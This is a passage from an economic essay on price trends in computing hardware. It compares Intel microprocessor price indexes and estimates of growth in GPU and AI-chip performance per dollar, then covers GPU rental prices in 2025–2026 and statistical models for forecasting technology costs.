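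Byrne and colleagues offer two explanations. Intel may have given large customers growing discounts that did not appear on its price lists; according to one report, its rebates to Dell totaled $4.3 billion between 2003 and 2007. Or Intel may have charged the listed prices, in which case few customers would have bought the older chips. A matched-model index is inaccurate in both cases because it tracks prices that hardly anyone paid. Byrne and colleagues built such an index from Intel's lists and found that it closely matched the official one, so the official index very probably reflects those lists.

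For their own index, they matched 177 of Intel's desktop processors, about half of the total, to SPEC scores. They estimated a separate regression for each pair of neighbouring years:

ln(price) = *a* + *b* × ln(SPEC score) + *d* × (1 if the price is from the second year, otherwise 0)

The coefficient *d* gives the change in price between the two years for chips of equal performance. Byrne and colleagues preferred the version that used only prices from a chip's first four quarters, when list prices were most likely to reflect what buyers paid. They also ran the regression with prices for chips of all ages, and again with technical characteristics (clock speed, number of cores, memory on the chip and four others) in place of the SPEC score.

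| Fall in price per year | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC scores, first-year prices | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| SPEC scores, all prices | 40% | 42% | 27% |
| Chip characteristics, first-year prices | 41% | 18% | 14% |
| Official index | 48% | 26% | 6% |

The preferred and official indexes agree closely up to 2004, while Intel was still cutting the prices of old chips, and diverge after it stopped. This is what one would expect if the official index had become biased. By 2013, a dollar bought almost 1,900 times as much processor quality as in 2000 according to the preferred index, but about 70 times as much according to the official one.

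The size of the recent decline is less certain than the table suggests, because much of it comes from one year. Prices in the preferred index fell by 64% between 2010 and 2011, but by an average of 32% in the other three years after 2009. When prices of all ages are included, the 2010–2011 decline is only 35%.

The chips with SPEC scores may also be unrepresentative. Their average launch price fell from $511 in the early 2000s to $210 after 2010, while the average for chips without scores fell from $198 to $170. To check for bias, Byrne and colleagues compared matched-model indexes for the two groups and found similar trends. But they also argue that a matched-model index misses price falls that arrive with new chips, so this check is weak for the years after 2004.

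Another problem is that their index does not measure the price of a computation. In the first-year regressions after 2007, *b* is about 2.6 or higher, so a chip with a 10% better score sold for at least 28% more. If a new chip is 29% faster than last year's at the same price, the price per unit of performance has fallen by 22%, but the index falls by about 48%, because 1.29^2.6 is 1.94. That may be a fair estimate of what the extra speed is worth to buyers, who pay a large premium for the fastest chips, but it exaggerates the fall in what they pay for a given number of operations.

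Byrne and colleagues report that desktop throughput grew by 29% a year from 2004 to 2013, and that the average list price of new chips fell by 11% a year from 2000 to 2013. Together, these rates imply about 45% more performance per dollar each year, equivalent to a price fall of 31%. This simpler calculation shows a slower fall than their index, but still a much faster one than the official index after 2009. It, too, covers only chips with SPEC scores, whose prices fell the most.

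### Flamm's evidence of a real slowdown

Flamm, an economist at the University of Texas, also used Intel's lists but concluded that the slowdown was real. He ran a regression for each pair of consecutive price lists, controlling for about a dozen characteristics of each chip, including its architecture (the basic design it shares with related models). He repeated the analysis with the lowest prices that a website had collected from online shops.

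| Fall in price per year | Flamm, list prices | Flamm, online shops | Official index |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2001 – April 2004 | 50% | 40% | 47% |
| April 2004 – January 2006 | 10% | 5% | 25% |
| January 2006 – January 2009 | 35% | 20% | 29% |
| January 2009 – November 2010 | 13% | 16% | 11% |
| November 2010 – July 2014 | 3.5% | no data | 4% |

Prices from online shops are useful because they do not come from Intel. Byrne and colleagues reply that these prices show only what small buyers paid. Dell or HP could have received growing discounts without any effect on shop prices. Nobody outside Intel has the prices of individual chips needed to check whether this happened.

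Flamm attributes the fast decline in Byrne and colleagues' index to variables missing from their regression. Features such as power consumption and built-in graphics affect what a chip costs to make and what buyers will pay, so in a regression on speed alone, their effects may appear as price changes over time. In a market he simulated, the quality-adjusted price falls by $10, but a regression on speed alone estimates a fall of $75. The simulated chips cost about $8,600 on average, so the error is less than 1% of the price. The simulation shows that such a bias is possible, but an error of that size could not turn a 4% decline into one of 42%.

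The two sides also disagree about whether technical characteristics capture performance. They clearly do not in the regression that Byrne and colleagues estimated, which implies that the quality of Intel's chips did not improve at all between 2010 and 2013, even though SPEC scores kept rising. Flamm answers that a few characteristics, including architecture, explain 99% of the variation in benchmark scores between processors, and that his regression therefore already accounts for performance.

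Including architecture creates a different problem. Flamm gives each architecture its own baseline price. When a new architecture goes on sale, its baseline absorbs any advantage it has over older chips at the same price, so the index can change only through chips whose architecture was on both price lists being compared. If Intel keeps its list prices unchanged, the index hardly moves, as with a matched-model index. From late 2010 to 2014, Flamm's regression index fell by 3.5% a year and his matched-model index by 2.3%. The similarity of these rates is therefore weak evidence that new chips brought no gain.

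Flamm has better evidence from manufacturing. The cost of a transistor is the cost of processing a unit area of silicon multiplied by the area the transistor occupies. If each new generation of manufacturing technology halves that area and the processing cost stays constant, the cost of a transistor falls 21% a year when generations arrive every three years and 29% a year when they arrive every two. Intel introduced a new generation roughly every two years from the mid-1990s until 2014, but the next one took about five. Intel's cost projections implied a decline of 21% a year if that generation arrived in 2017 as planned. Because it was delayed to 2019, the decline was about 10% a year.

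Chip designers that pay outside factories to make their products had trouble earlier, and complained that transistors had stopped getting cheaper around 2012. Nvidia and AMD used the same manufacturing technology for graphics chips from 2011 to 2016, skipping a generation.

Intel's own cost figures are harder to interpret. In 2012 it told investors that the cost of a transistor had fallen almost ninefold between 2004 and 2012, but in 2015 it showed a fall of less than fourfold for the same period. Flamm thinks Intel had switched from the density of its actual chips to a theoretical measure. The decline slows after 2007 in the 2012 figures but speeds up at the end in the 2015 figures.

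Transistor costs fell by 18% a year between 2010 and 2012 according to the 2012 version, and by 13% a year according to the 2015 version, which also shows a fall of 19% a year from 2012 to 2014. In these years, Flamm's price index fell much more slowly than transistor costs, and Byrne and colleagues' index fell much faster. Better designs can explain part of the faster fall, because they get more performance from each transistor. The large premium that Byrne and colleagues' regression puts on speed explains another part. Flamm's slower rate would mean that Intel kept most of its savings as profit, unless his index missed gains from new chips.

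Microprocessor prices fell fastest in the 1990s, but some of that decline came from lower profit margins rather than better technology. Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, found that Intel's markups on microprocessors shrank substantially during the decade. A later slowdown in price declines would therefore overstate the slowdown in technology.

Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope* reports that Byrne and colleagues acknowledged that official prices for whole computers had not fallen as quickly as their chip index would suggest, and thought the computer index might be faulty too. But processors make up only part of a computer's price. The share was 27% in Nordhaus's 2005 Dell, so a 42% fall in processor prices would lower that computer's price by just 11%. Flamm puts the official decline for desktops and laptops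 at mostly 10–20% a year in the later years of his data, which is compatible with rapidly falling processor prices.

The evidence for a slowdown is strongest after 2014, when Intel's new generations began to arrive late. Byrne and colleagues' data end in 2013, but they expected that a slower cycle might make prices fall more slowly after that. From 2009 to 2013, processor prices probably fell by more than the official 6% a year but less than 42%. Later official data can't narrow this range, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped publishing its microprocessor index in April 2015, apparently to protect the confidentiality of the companies that supplied the prices. In a presentation of his research, Flamm (2017) described US public data on chip prices as "non-existent".

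## Graphics processors and AI accelerators: why estimates of the trend differ

The parallel design of GPUs suits neural networks, whose computation consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so AI developers run nearly all their training on GPUs or similar custom chips. AI forecasters therefore need the price trend for these chips more than the trend for CPUs. Published estimates of how long GPU computing per dollar takes to grow tenfold range from four to 17 years. Most of this range arises because the studies measure different kinds of arithmetic, include different chips and use different prices.

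### Estimates from 2017 to 2022

In 2017, AI Impacts estimated that the price of computing on the cheapest GPUs was falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with every four years over the previous 25 years. It used launch prices and peak FP32 speeds, mostly from Wikipedia, for Nvidia and AMD GPUs and Intel's Xeon Phi processors, and left out the many chips without a listed price. The range is wide because progress on its chart could be read as anything from half an order of magnitude in eight years to a full order of magnitude in ten. As a check, AI Impacts used archived pages from Passmark, a site that ranks GPUs by benchmark score per dollar at current prices. The highest score per dollar on those pages grew tenfold every 12 years, with no sign of a slowdown by early 2017.

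Asya Bergal compared launch prices with street prices in AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020). She collected 38,138 street prices for 352 GPUs from Passmark, which appeared to take them from Amazon, Newegg and eBay. To keep brief sales of a few cards from setting the trend, she discarded the cheapest 5% of the data in each 10- or 30-day period, then fitted a curve to the cheapest remaining data. She also measured price per FLOPS for three kinds of arithmetic, including fused multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step. Nvidia's newest chips had special circuits for it.

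| Time to a factor of ten | Launch prices | Street prices |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 12.5 years | 17 years |
| FP16 | 8 years | 10 years |
| FP16, fused multiply-add | 4 years | 4.5 years |

The FP32 launch prices begin in 2007 and the street prices in 2011, while the FP16 data cover only about five years. Bergal preferred the street prices because they were closer to what people paid. Epoch AI later summarised her FP32 result as a doubling every 4.4 years, between the 3.8 years implied by her launch prices and the 5.1 years implied by her street prices. Demand from cryptocurrency miners raised GPU prices in 2017, but this hardly affected the FP32 estimate, which is 16 years for a tenfold improvement if the data stop at the end of 2016.

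In 2022, Epoch AI found much faster progress. It merged two existing data sets that included prices into a sample of 470 Nvidia, AMD and Intel GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. FP32 performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. That is growth of 33% a year, or tenfold every 8.2 years.

Epoch AI also estimated doubling times for two smaller groups. The doubling time was 2.07 years (1.54 to 3.13) for the 26 GPUs in its data that researchers had used to train prominent machine-learning models, and 2.95 years (2.54 to 3.52) for the GPU with the best performance per dollar in each month. The first group's interval includes the estimate for all GPUs, so the GPUs used for machine learning may not have improved faster than the rest. Epoch AI also suspected that AI laboratories had moved from mid-range GPUs to better ones over the period,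 which would steepen the trend without extra progress in hardware. It concluded that about 2.5 years was the best estimate.

### Epoch AI's series for 2023 to 2025

Epoch AI has since built a series from chip sales. For each quarter, it calculates

performance per dollar = Σ(performance × units sold) ÷ Σ(price × units sold)

where Σ means a sum over all 24 chips in the data, and performance is in peak bit-operations per second. The result is an average weighted by spending. The table below applies the formula to Epoch AI's figures for five of the quarters. Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the GB200 and GB300.

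| Quarter | Average performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Share of spending on Blackwell chips |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

Performance per dollar grew by an average of 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell.

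Three years of data with one change of chip generation are a weak basis for a long-term rate. The 49% comes from a line fitted to all twelve quarters, while a line from the first quarter to the last rises by 40% a year. Most spending had moved to Blackwell by the end of 2025, and the average rose by only about 2% in the final quarter. Epoch AI also assigns every chip except the H100 a single price, so the series misses later price changes for those chips. The series ends before most of the memory shortage could affect it.

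A comparison of two chips over a longer period gives a similar rate. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, a chip from 2016, at about 5.5 times the price in constant dollars. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 36-fold (200/5.5), which is 5.2 doublings. The GB300 first appears in the sales data in 2025, nine years after the P100, so each doubling took 1.7 years, again a rise of about 49% a year. Performance alone doubled every 1.2 years, but the price rose by 21% a year.

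### Nvidia's data-centre GPUs since 2007

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) has the longest series for data-centre chips, with specifications for 102 GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. FP16 performance per dollar grew by 40.8% a year, doubling every 2.0 years, and FP32 performance per dollar grew by 31.3% a year, doubling every 2.5 years.

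These rates use launch prices that are not adjusted for inflation. US inflation averaged about 2.5% a year over the period, so the rates in constant dollars would be about 44% and 35%. Prices are the weakest part of the data, because Nvidia typically announces no official price for its top data-centre GPUs and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of the chips out of their per-dollar estimates.

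The next table compares the main estimates, with the price declines from the AI Impacts studies converted into growth in computing per dollar.

| Study | Chips | Precision | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2017 | cheapest GPUs, launch prices | FP32 | 15–26% | 3.0–4.8 years |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | cheapest GPUs, street prices | FP32 | 15% | 5.1 years |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | cheapest GPUs, street prices | FP16, fused multiply-add | 67% | 1.4 years |
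| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs of all kinds | FP32 | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs | FP32 | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs | FP16 | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | AI chips, weighted by spending | operations × bits | 49% | 1.7 years |

### Lower precision

Numerical precision makes the largest difference to estimates of the trend. Bergal's slowest and fastest estimates from street prices differ mainly in the type of arithmetic she measured, although the FP16 data also start later.

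Halving the number of bits in each number usually doubles a chip's peak speed, because circuits for shorter numbers take up less space. Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit numbers (FP16) in 2016, and in 2017 it added tensor cores, circuits designed for the tables of numbers in neural networks. An ordinary GPU core does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, while a first-generation tensor core did 64 of each, enough to multiply two four-by-four tables of 16-bit numbers and add a third.

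FP16 hardware and tensor cores together raised the FP16 speed of Nvidia's best chips by about a factor of ten, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Earlier GPUs had no FP16 hardware, so the authors use those GPUs' FP32 speeds in the FP16 series, and the whole gain appears as growth in that series. A tenfold gain over 18 years equals about 14% a year. Without it, FP16 performance per dollar would have grown by roughly 24% a year instead of 41%. AI developers did benefit from the gain, but adding tensor cores was a one-time improvement.

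The treatment of tensor cores also helps explain why researchers disagree about FP16. Epoch AI found in 2022 that FP16 performance per dollar doubled every 2.3 years, not significantly faster than FP32. That estimate was based on only 91 GPUs and had a confidence interval of 1.7 to 3.6 years. In later work, Epoch AI analysed tensor cores separately from ordinary cores and found that performance per dollar grew by 30% a year in both FP16 and FP32. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue for combining the two kinds of core in a single series because they compete for space on the same chip. The combined series shows the gain for a buyer who moved from ordinary cores to tensor cores.

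The effect is greatest in "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In 2024 Nvidia claimed a thousandfold gain in AI computing over eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200, a Blackwell chip. The first figure is for 16-bit numbers and the second for 4-bit numbers, which accounts for a factor of four. The second also assumes sparsity, a feature that doubles peak speed if at least two of every four numbers are zero. Without these two differences, the gain is about 130 times, or 84% a year instead of 138%. Designers can halve the precision only twice more, from four bits to one, and each halving reduces accuracy.

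Epoch AI multiplies operations by bits, which corrects for most of this effect but not all of it. The B300, which is closely related to the GB300, performs 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 14,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers, or 36,000 trillion and 56,000 trillion bit-operations. The P100 performs 19 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 304 trillion bit-operations, so by this measure the B300 is 118 times as fast with 8-bit numbers and 184 times as fast with 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI's factor of 200 for the GB300 evidently uses the 4-bit speed. With a factor of 118, performance per dollar would have doubled every 2.0 years since 2016, growing 41% a year instead of 49%. The 49% rate therefore applies only to programs that use 4-bit numbers.

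Conversely, series that measure only high-precision performance can understate progress, because chipmakers have devoted less of each chip to high-precision arithmetic. AI Impacts found no improvement in 64-bit performance per dollar over five years and disregarded the result for this reason. Nvidia's later chips support this interpretation. The B300 has so few 64-bit circuits that AMD's best GPU of 2025 is 63 times as fast at 64-bit arithmetic. A similar shift of chip space from FP32 to FP16 may partly explain why growth in Coyle and Hampton's GPU index slowed after 2015.

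### Gaming chips and data-centre chips

Data-centre GPUs have gained speed faster than GPUs in general, but their prices have also risen faster. In Epoch AI's 2022 data, which cover GPUs of all kinds, FP32 speed grew by 35% a year and prices by about 2%. For Nvidia's data-centre chips, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FP32 speed grew by 51% a year and launch prices by 15%. Performance per dollar grew at almost the same rate in both samples, 33% and 31% a year. The choice between gaming and data-centre chips therefore affects forecasts of a single chip's speed much more than forecasts of how much computing a dollar will buy.

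Del Sozzo and colleagues contrast their results with those of Martin Baily and colleagues, who studied Nvidia and AMD GPUs from laptops to data centres. Baily and colleagues reported that the price of FP32 computing fell by about 24% a year, which would mean 32% more computing per dollar each year, close to the other two FP32 estimates. But they also reported that speed grew by 23% a year and prices fell by 1%, which together give 24% more computing per dollar. They may therefore have reported the growth in computing per dollar as a fall in price.

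Selecting chips by how people used them can also bias a trend. Our World in Data's chart includes only GPUs designed for machine learning or used to train AI models with more than a billion parameters. If developers of large models have become more careful to buy the best value, some of the apparent progress in hardware will come from that change in buying. Epoch AI suspected this bias in its own group of machine-learning GPUs.

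### Cheapest chips, average spending and sellers' margins

The best performance per dollar has generally improved more slowly than the average. In Epoch AI's 2022 data, performance per dollar grew by 26% a year for the best GPU in each month and by 33% for all GPUs, so the typical GPU was catching up with the best. This explains part of the gap between Epoch AI's main estimate and those of AI Impacts, which also followed the cheapest computing available.

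The trends in the two measures have diverged further since 2023. Google's TPU v6e, which has the best performance per dollar in Epoch AI's sales data, first appears in the third quarter of 2024 with a score of 5.68. It was still the best at the end of 2025, and its score had risen to 5.88 only because of the adjustment for inflation. The best-chip measure therefore shows no progress over this period, while the average weighted by spending more than doubled, from 1.03 to 2.32.

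The TPU leads partly because Epoch AI prices it at production cost and Nvidia's chips at their sale price. The TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, so the lead would disappear if Google sold the chip for 2.5 times its cost, a gross margin of 60%. A constant margin would raise or lower the whole price curve without changing its slope. But if Nvidia's margin grew, performance per dollar would rise more slowly at sale prices than at production cost. Google has recently begun to sell TPUs to other companies, which should eventually provide market prices for comparison.

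Street prices explain some of the remaining gap between Epoch AI's and AI Impacts' estimates. Bergal had expected them to capture the discounts on older GPUs, but they fell more slowly than launch prices. One reason is that at the beginning of 2011, the cheapest computing already cost somewhat less at street prices than at launch prices. If both series start in 2011, the price of computing takes 13.5 years to fall by a factor of ten at launch prices and 17 years at street prices, so the later start explains only about one year of the original difference.

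### Peak and achieved speed

Every estimate in the table uses peak speed, and AI Impacts assumed in 2017 that real programs reach a roughly constant share of it. That assumption is doubtful for programs limited by how quickly data arrive from memory. If a new chip does arithmetic three times as fast but reads memory only 1.5 times as fast, such a program will run only 1.5 times as fast.

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the rate at which Nvidia's chips can read their memory grew by 23% a year, compared with 62% for FP16 speed. Per dollar, memory speed grew by 7.8% a year, a doubling every nine years, and memory capacity grew by 9%. For a program limited entirely by memory, progress since 2007 has been slower than even the lowest estimate in the table. The published peak speeds are also for a boosted clock, which the chips can sustain only briefly before they overheat.

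Recent evidence from AI services suggests that peak speed can also understate progress. A November 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak capacity for 8-bit computing grew only 2.6-fold. Useful work per unit of peak speed therefore rose by 77%. Better software and faster links between chips can have this effect because they let programs use more of the available arithmetic speed. The figures cover only one year and one kind of work, so they do not show that peak speed generally understates progress.

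### Electricity and the cost of owning a chip

Electricity is a small part of the cost of using an AI chip. A B300 is rated at 1,100 watts, so at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour it uses 11 cents' worth of electricity an hour. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that GPUs account for about 40% of the power used in AI data centres, which would bring the total, including cooling and other equipment, to about 28 cents. In October 2026 the cloud company Nebius charged $9.50 an hour for the same chip.

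Electricity's share of the total cost of computing has probably been falling, since chips' power consumption has risen more slowly than their prices. For the most powerful Nvidia chip of each year, FP16 performance per watt grew by 55% a year and performance per dollar by about 38%. Estimates that leave out electricity therefore slightly understate how quickly the total cost of computing fell.

The purchase price matters far more, and its effect on hourly cost depends on how long the chip remains useful. A $26,000 H100 that runs continuously costs 99 cents an hour if its owner writes it off over three years, but only 49 cents over six. Until late 2025 many analysts thought six years was too long. They expected newer chips to make the H100 nearly worthless, because Blackwell computes at a much lower cost.

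### Rental prices in 2025 and 2026

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. The research firm surveys more than 100 cloud companies, buyers and sellers each month and checks their answers against transactions.

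SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand from AI agents and from services that generate images and video. The memory shortage also contributed by making servers more expensive, which led some cloud companies to delay or cancel new capacity. By March, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

Other sources also report that rents rose in 2026, but differ on how much. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) uses figures from the data company Silicon Data. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports data from Ornn, another price tracker, that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had published. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) gives Nebius's list prices.

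| Chip | Period | Change in hourly rent | Data from |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | October 2025 – March 2026 | $1.70 to $2.35 (38%) | SemiAnalysis |
| H100 | January – August 2026 | just under $2 to nearly $3 | Silicon Data |
| H100 | January – October 2026 | 35% | Ornn |
| H200 | January – October 2026 | 160% | Ornn |
| B200 | January – August 2026 | just under $5 to $5.50–5.80 | Silicon Data |
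| B200 | January – October 2026 | 120% | Ornn |
| H100, list price | 1 October 2026 | $3.85 to $4.50 (17%) | Nebius |
| B300, list price | 1 October 2026 | $7.85 to $9.50 (21%) | Nebius |

The two estimates for the B200 differ mainly because they start at different levels. Silicon Data priced the chip at almost $5 an hour in January, while the investor Tunguz reports Ornn's price as $2.31 in early March and $4.95 six weeks later. The sources therefore agree fairly closely on the price after April, and the 120% increase may mostly reflect unusually low prices in Ornn's data at the start of the year.

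Advertised rents are a poor guide to what customers pay. Cloud companies set a fixed price for on-demand chips and change it only when too many sit idle or none are left, so the price stays flat for months and then jumps, as Nebius's did. SemiAnalysis adds that most rentals run for six months or longer at privately negotiated prices, which often move before the advertised ones. In mid-October 2026, an index of H100 transactions was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

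Changes in the mix of chips can also distort an average. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) reports that the median advertised rent for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. But that group now includes the B300, which did not exist in 2024, so the increase does not mean that the same chip costs 2.6 times as much to rent. The median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, while the median for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06.

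SemiAnalysis's contract prices are the best measure of like-for-like change because they follow one chip and one contract length. A customer who signed in March 2026 received 28% less computing per dollar than one who signed five months earlier. That drop undid about ten months of progress at Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year.

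## How far ahead a price trend can be projected

Kryder and Kim's forecast for hard disks failed because the growth rate they extended did not last. To learn how often this happens, researchers have applied simple forecasting rules to earlier price data for dozens of technologies and compared the forecasts with later prices.

### Does cost follow time or production?

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six rules on 62 technologies, from transistors and DRAM to beer and aluminium. One was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls at a constant rate over time:

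cost = *B* × *e*^(−*mt*)

Another was Wright's law, after Theodore Wright, who proposed in 1936 that aeroplanes became cheaper as manufacturers built more of them:

cost = *B* × *x*^(−*w*)

Here *t* is time in years, *x* is the total number of units ever produced, and *B*, *m* and *w* are constants that differ between technologies. If *w* is 0.5, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 29%. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn from experience. The other four rules used annual production (to capture economies of scale), combined two of these variables, or applied Wright's law with a delay of one year.

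Nagy and colleagues tested the rules by hindcasting. They picked a past year, fitted each rule to the data before it, forecast the cost in later years, and measured the error as the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs. They repeated this for every possible pair of starting year and forecast year in records spanning 10 to 39 years. One rule, which combined time with cumulative production, fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so poor that they dropped it.

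Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Forecast errors varied about ten times more between technologies than between rules, so choosing the best rule improves a forecast only a little. Errors grew steadily with the length of the forecast. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two in either direction. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of a factor of about five.

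The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially too. If *x* grows at a rate *g*, time equals ln(*x*)/*g* plus a constant, so Moore's law becomes Wright's law with *w* = *m*/*g*. Nagy and colleagues found that this relation held closely in their data. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirmed that when one law has a large error, the other usually has a similar error in the same direction.

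Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts only when production growth changes, which could soon matter for AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. If Wright's law explained all of that progress, *w* would be 0.44. If sales growth then slowed to 1.5-fold a year, Wright's law would predict that performance per dollar would eventually grow by only 19% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 49%. Recent data give Wright's law little support over short periods, since sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but performance per dollar hardly improved until mid-2024.

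### Why forecast errors grow

Fitting a line to past prices treats every departure from the trend as temporary. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, found that forecasts were more accurate on average if they treated each departure as permanent. Their model is a random walk with drift:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

where *y* is the natural logarithm of the cost, *μ* is its average yearly change (the drift), and *n* is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. If a shortage raises the price by half this year, the model expects next year's fall to start from the higher price.

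The forecast for *τ* years ahead is today's *y* plus *τ* times the estimated drift. If the forecaster estimates the drift from *m* yearly changes, the variance of the error is

*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks, which accumulate year after year. The second comes from error in the estimated drift. This error repeats every year, so its effect on the forecast is proportional to *τ* and its contribution to the variance is proportional to *τ*². A longer record reduces only the second term. For a ten-year forecast, the sum in the brackets is 10 + 20 = 30 with a record of five yearly changes and 10 + 2.8 = 12.8 with a record of 36.

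Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, using five yearly changes for each forecast and horizons of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but their average square was about twice as large. Shocks seemed to carry over partly into the next year, so Farmer and Lafond replaced *n*ₜ with *v*ₜ + *θv*ₜ₋₁, where each *v* is an independent shock. A value of 0.63 for *θ* matched the observed errors, and the term in brackets became

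[−2*θ* + (1 + 2(*m* − 1)*θ*/*m* + *θ*²)(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)] ÷ (1 + *θ*²)

The test's 6,391 forecasts are less relevant to computing than their number suggests. Long records allow more forecasts, so US milk prices alone supplied about a fifth of them, while transistors, DRAM, hard disks and laser diodes together supplied 16%. Farmer and Lafond report that giving each technology equal weight made no qualitative difference. They left out 13 technologies without statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, so the test provides little evidence about technologies that never established a falling trend. Over periods longer than 11 years, progress tended to be somewhat slower than forecast.

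### Ten-year forecasts for memory and disks

Farmer and Lafond publish the drift and noise for each technology, which is enough to calculate forecasts for DRAM and hard disks. For DRAM, the expected change in the logarithm over ten years is −0.45 × 10 = −4.5, so the forecast is for the price to fall by a factor of *e*^4.5, or 90. With 36 yearly changes and *θ* = 0.63, the term in brackets is 23.1. Multiplying its square root, 4.8, by the noise of 0.38 gives a standard deviation of 1.83. Two standard deviations are therefore a factor of 39 above or below the forecast price.

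| | DRAM | Hard disks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of record | 37 years | 20 years |
| Drift per year (*μ*) | −0.45 | −0.58 |
| Noise (*K*) | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Median fall in price over ten years | 90 times | 330 times |
| Range of one standard deviation | 15 to 560 times | 62 to 1,800 times |
| Range of two standard deviations (about 95%) | 2.3 to 3,500 times | 12 to 9,400 times |

The same calculation shows how uncertain a forecast date is. The model's central forecast is that DRAM will fall to a ninetieth of its present price in ten years, but the 95% range for when it reaches that price runs from about five years to about 25. The upper end is beyond the 20-year limit of Farmer and Lafond's main test.

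Hard disk prices fell more slowly after 2010 than the forecast range allowed. Their drift of −0.58 corresponds to growth of 79% a year in bytes per dollar, almost exactly the rate between 1990 and 2010. Applying this drift to 2010 prices gives a forecast that disk storage would become about 1,050 times cheaper by 2022, with a 95% range of 23 to 48,000 times. It became about eight times cheaper, which is 2.5 standard deviations from the forecast, so the slowdown was probably a change in the trend itself.

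Forecasts for AI chips are even less certain because the best price series are short. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66% improvement a year would compound to a gain of between 22 and 160 times over ten years, but that interval covers only uncertainty in the fitted rate, not future shocks. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also noisier, and their fitted relationship implies noise of about 0.32 for a technology improving at 49% a year. If the trend is estimated from three yearly changes and shocks don't carry over from one year to the next, a range of just one standard deviation would be a gain of 6 to 450 times over ten years.

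### Current memory prices and the error bars

Applied to 2011 memory prices, the model gives a fall by a factor of 6 to 51,000 by early 2025 (95% range). Prices actually fell by a factor of about 8, which is slow but within the range. By late 2026 they should have fallen by a factor of at least 7. Instead, the shortage had raised the price of DRAM to about that of the cheapest memory in 2011, after inflation, which is outside the range.

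Comparing two shortages leads to a similar conclusion. TechRadar gives a 2018 peak of about $1 a gigabit for server memory, and an average of $1.90 for all DRAM in the third quarter of 2026. Starting from the 2018 peak, the model's upper limit for 2026 is 65 cents in 2018 dollars. Inflation and the difference between server memory and all DRAM are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

The speed of the rise is even harder to reconcile with the model. Micron's average price rose by about 180% in the year to September 2026, nearly four standard deviations above the expected change. A normal distribution would produce a shock that large less than once in 10,000 years. Farmer and Lafond found little sign of such extreme shocks in their forecast errors, but DRAM made up only a small part of their data.

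Forecasts depend on whether the shock is permanent. A random walk that starts at $1.90 a gigabit has a median forecast of about 2 cents in 2036. If prices first return to 25 cents, the same drift leads to 0.3 cents. Since scarcity seems to explain much of the current price, the random walk probably starts too high. Nagy and colleagues' method would instead put the forecast back on the fitted trend line at once. They accepted this for solar panels, whose price had recently risen because of material costs, because industry experts expected the increase to be brief.

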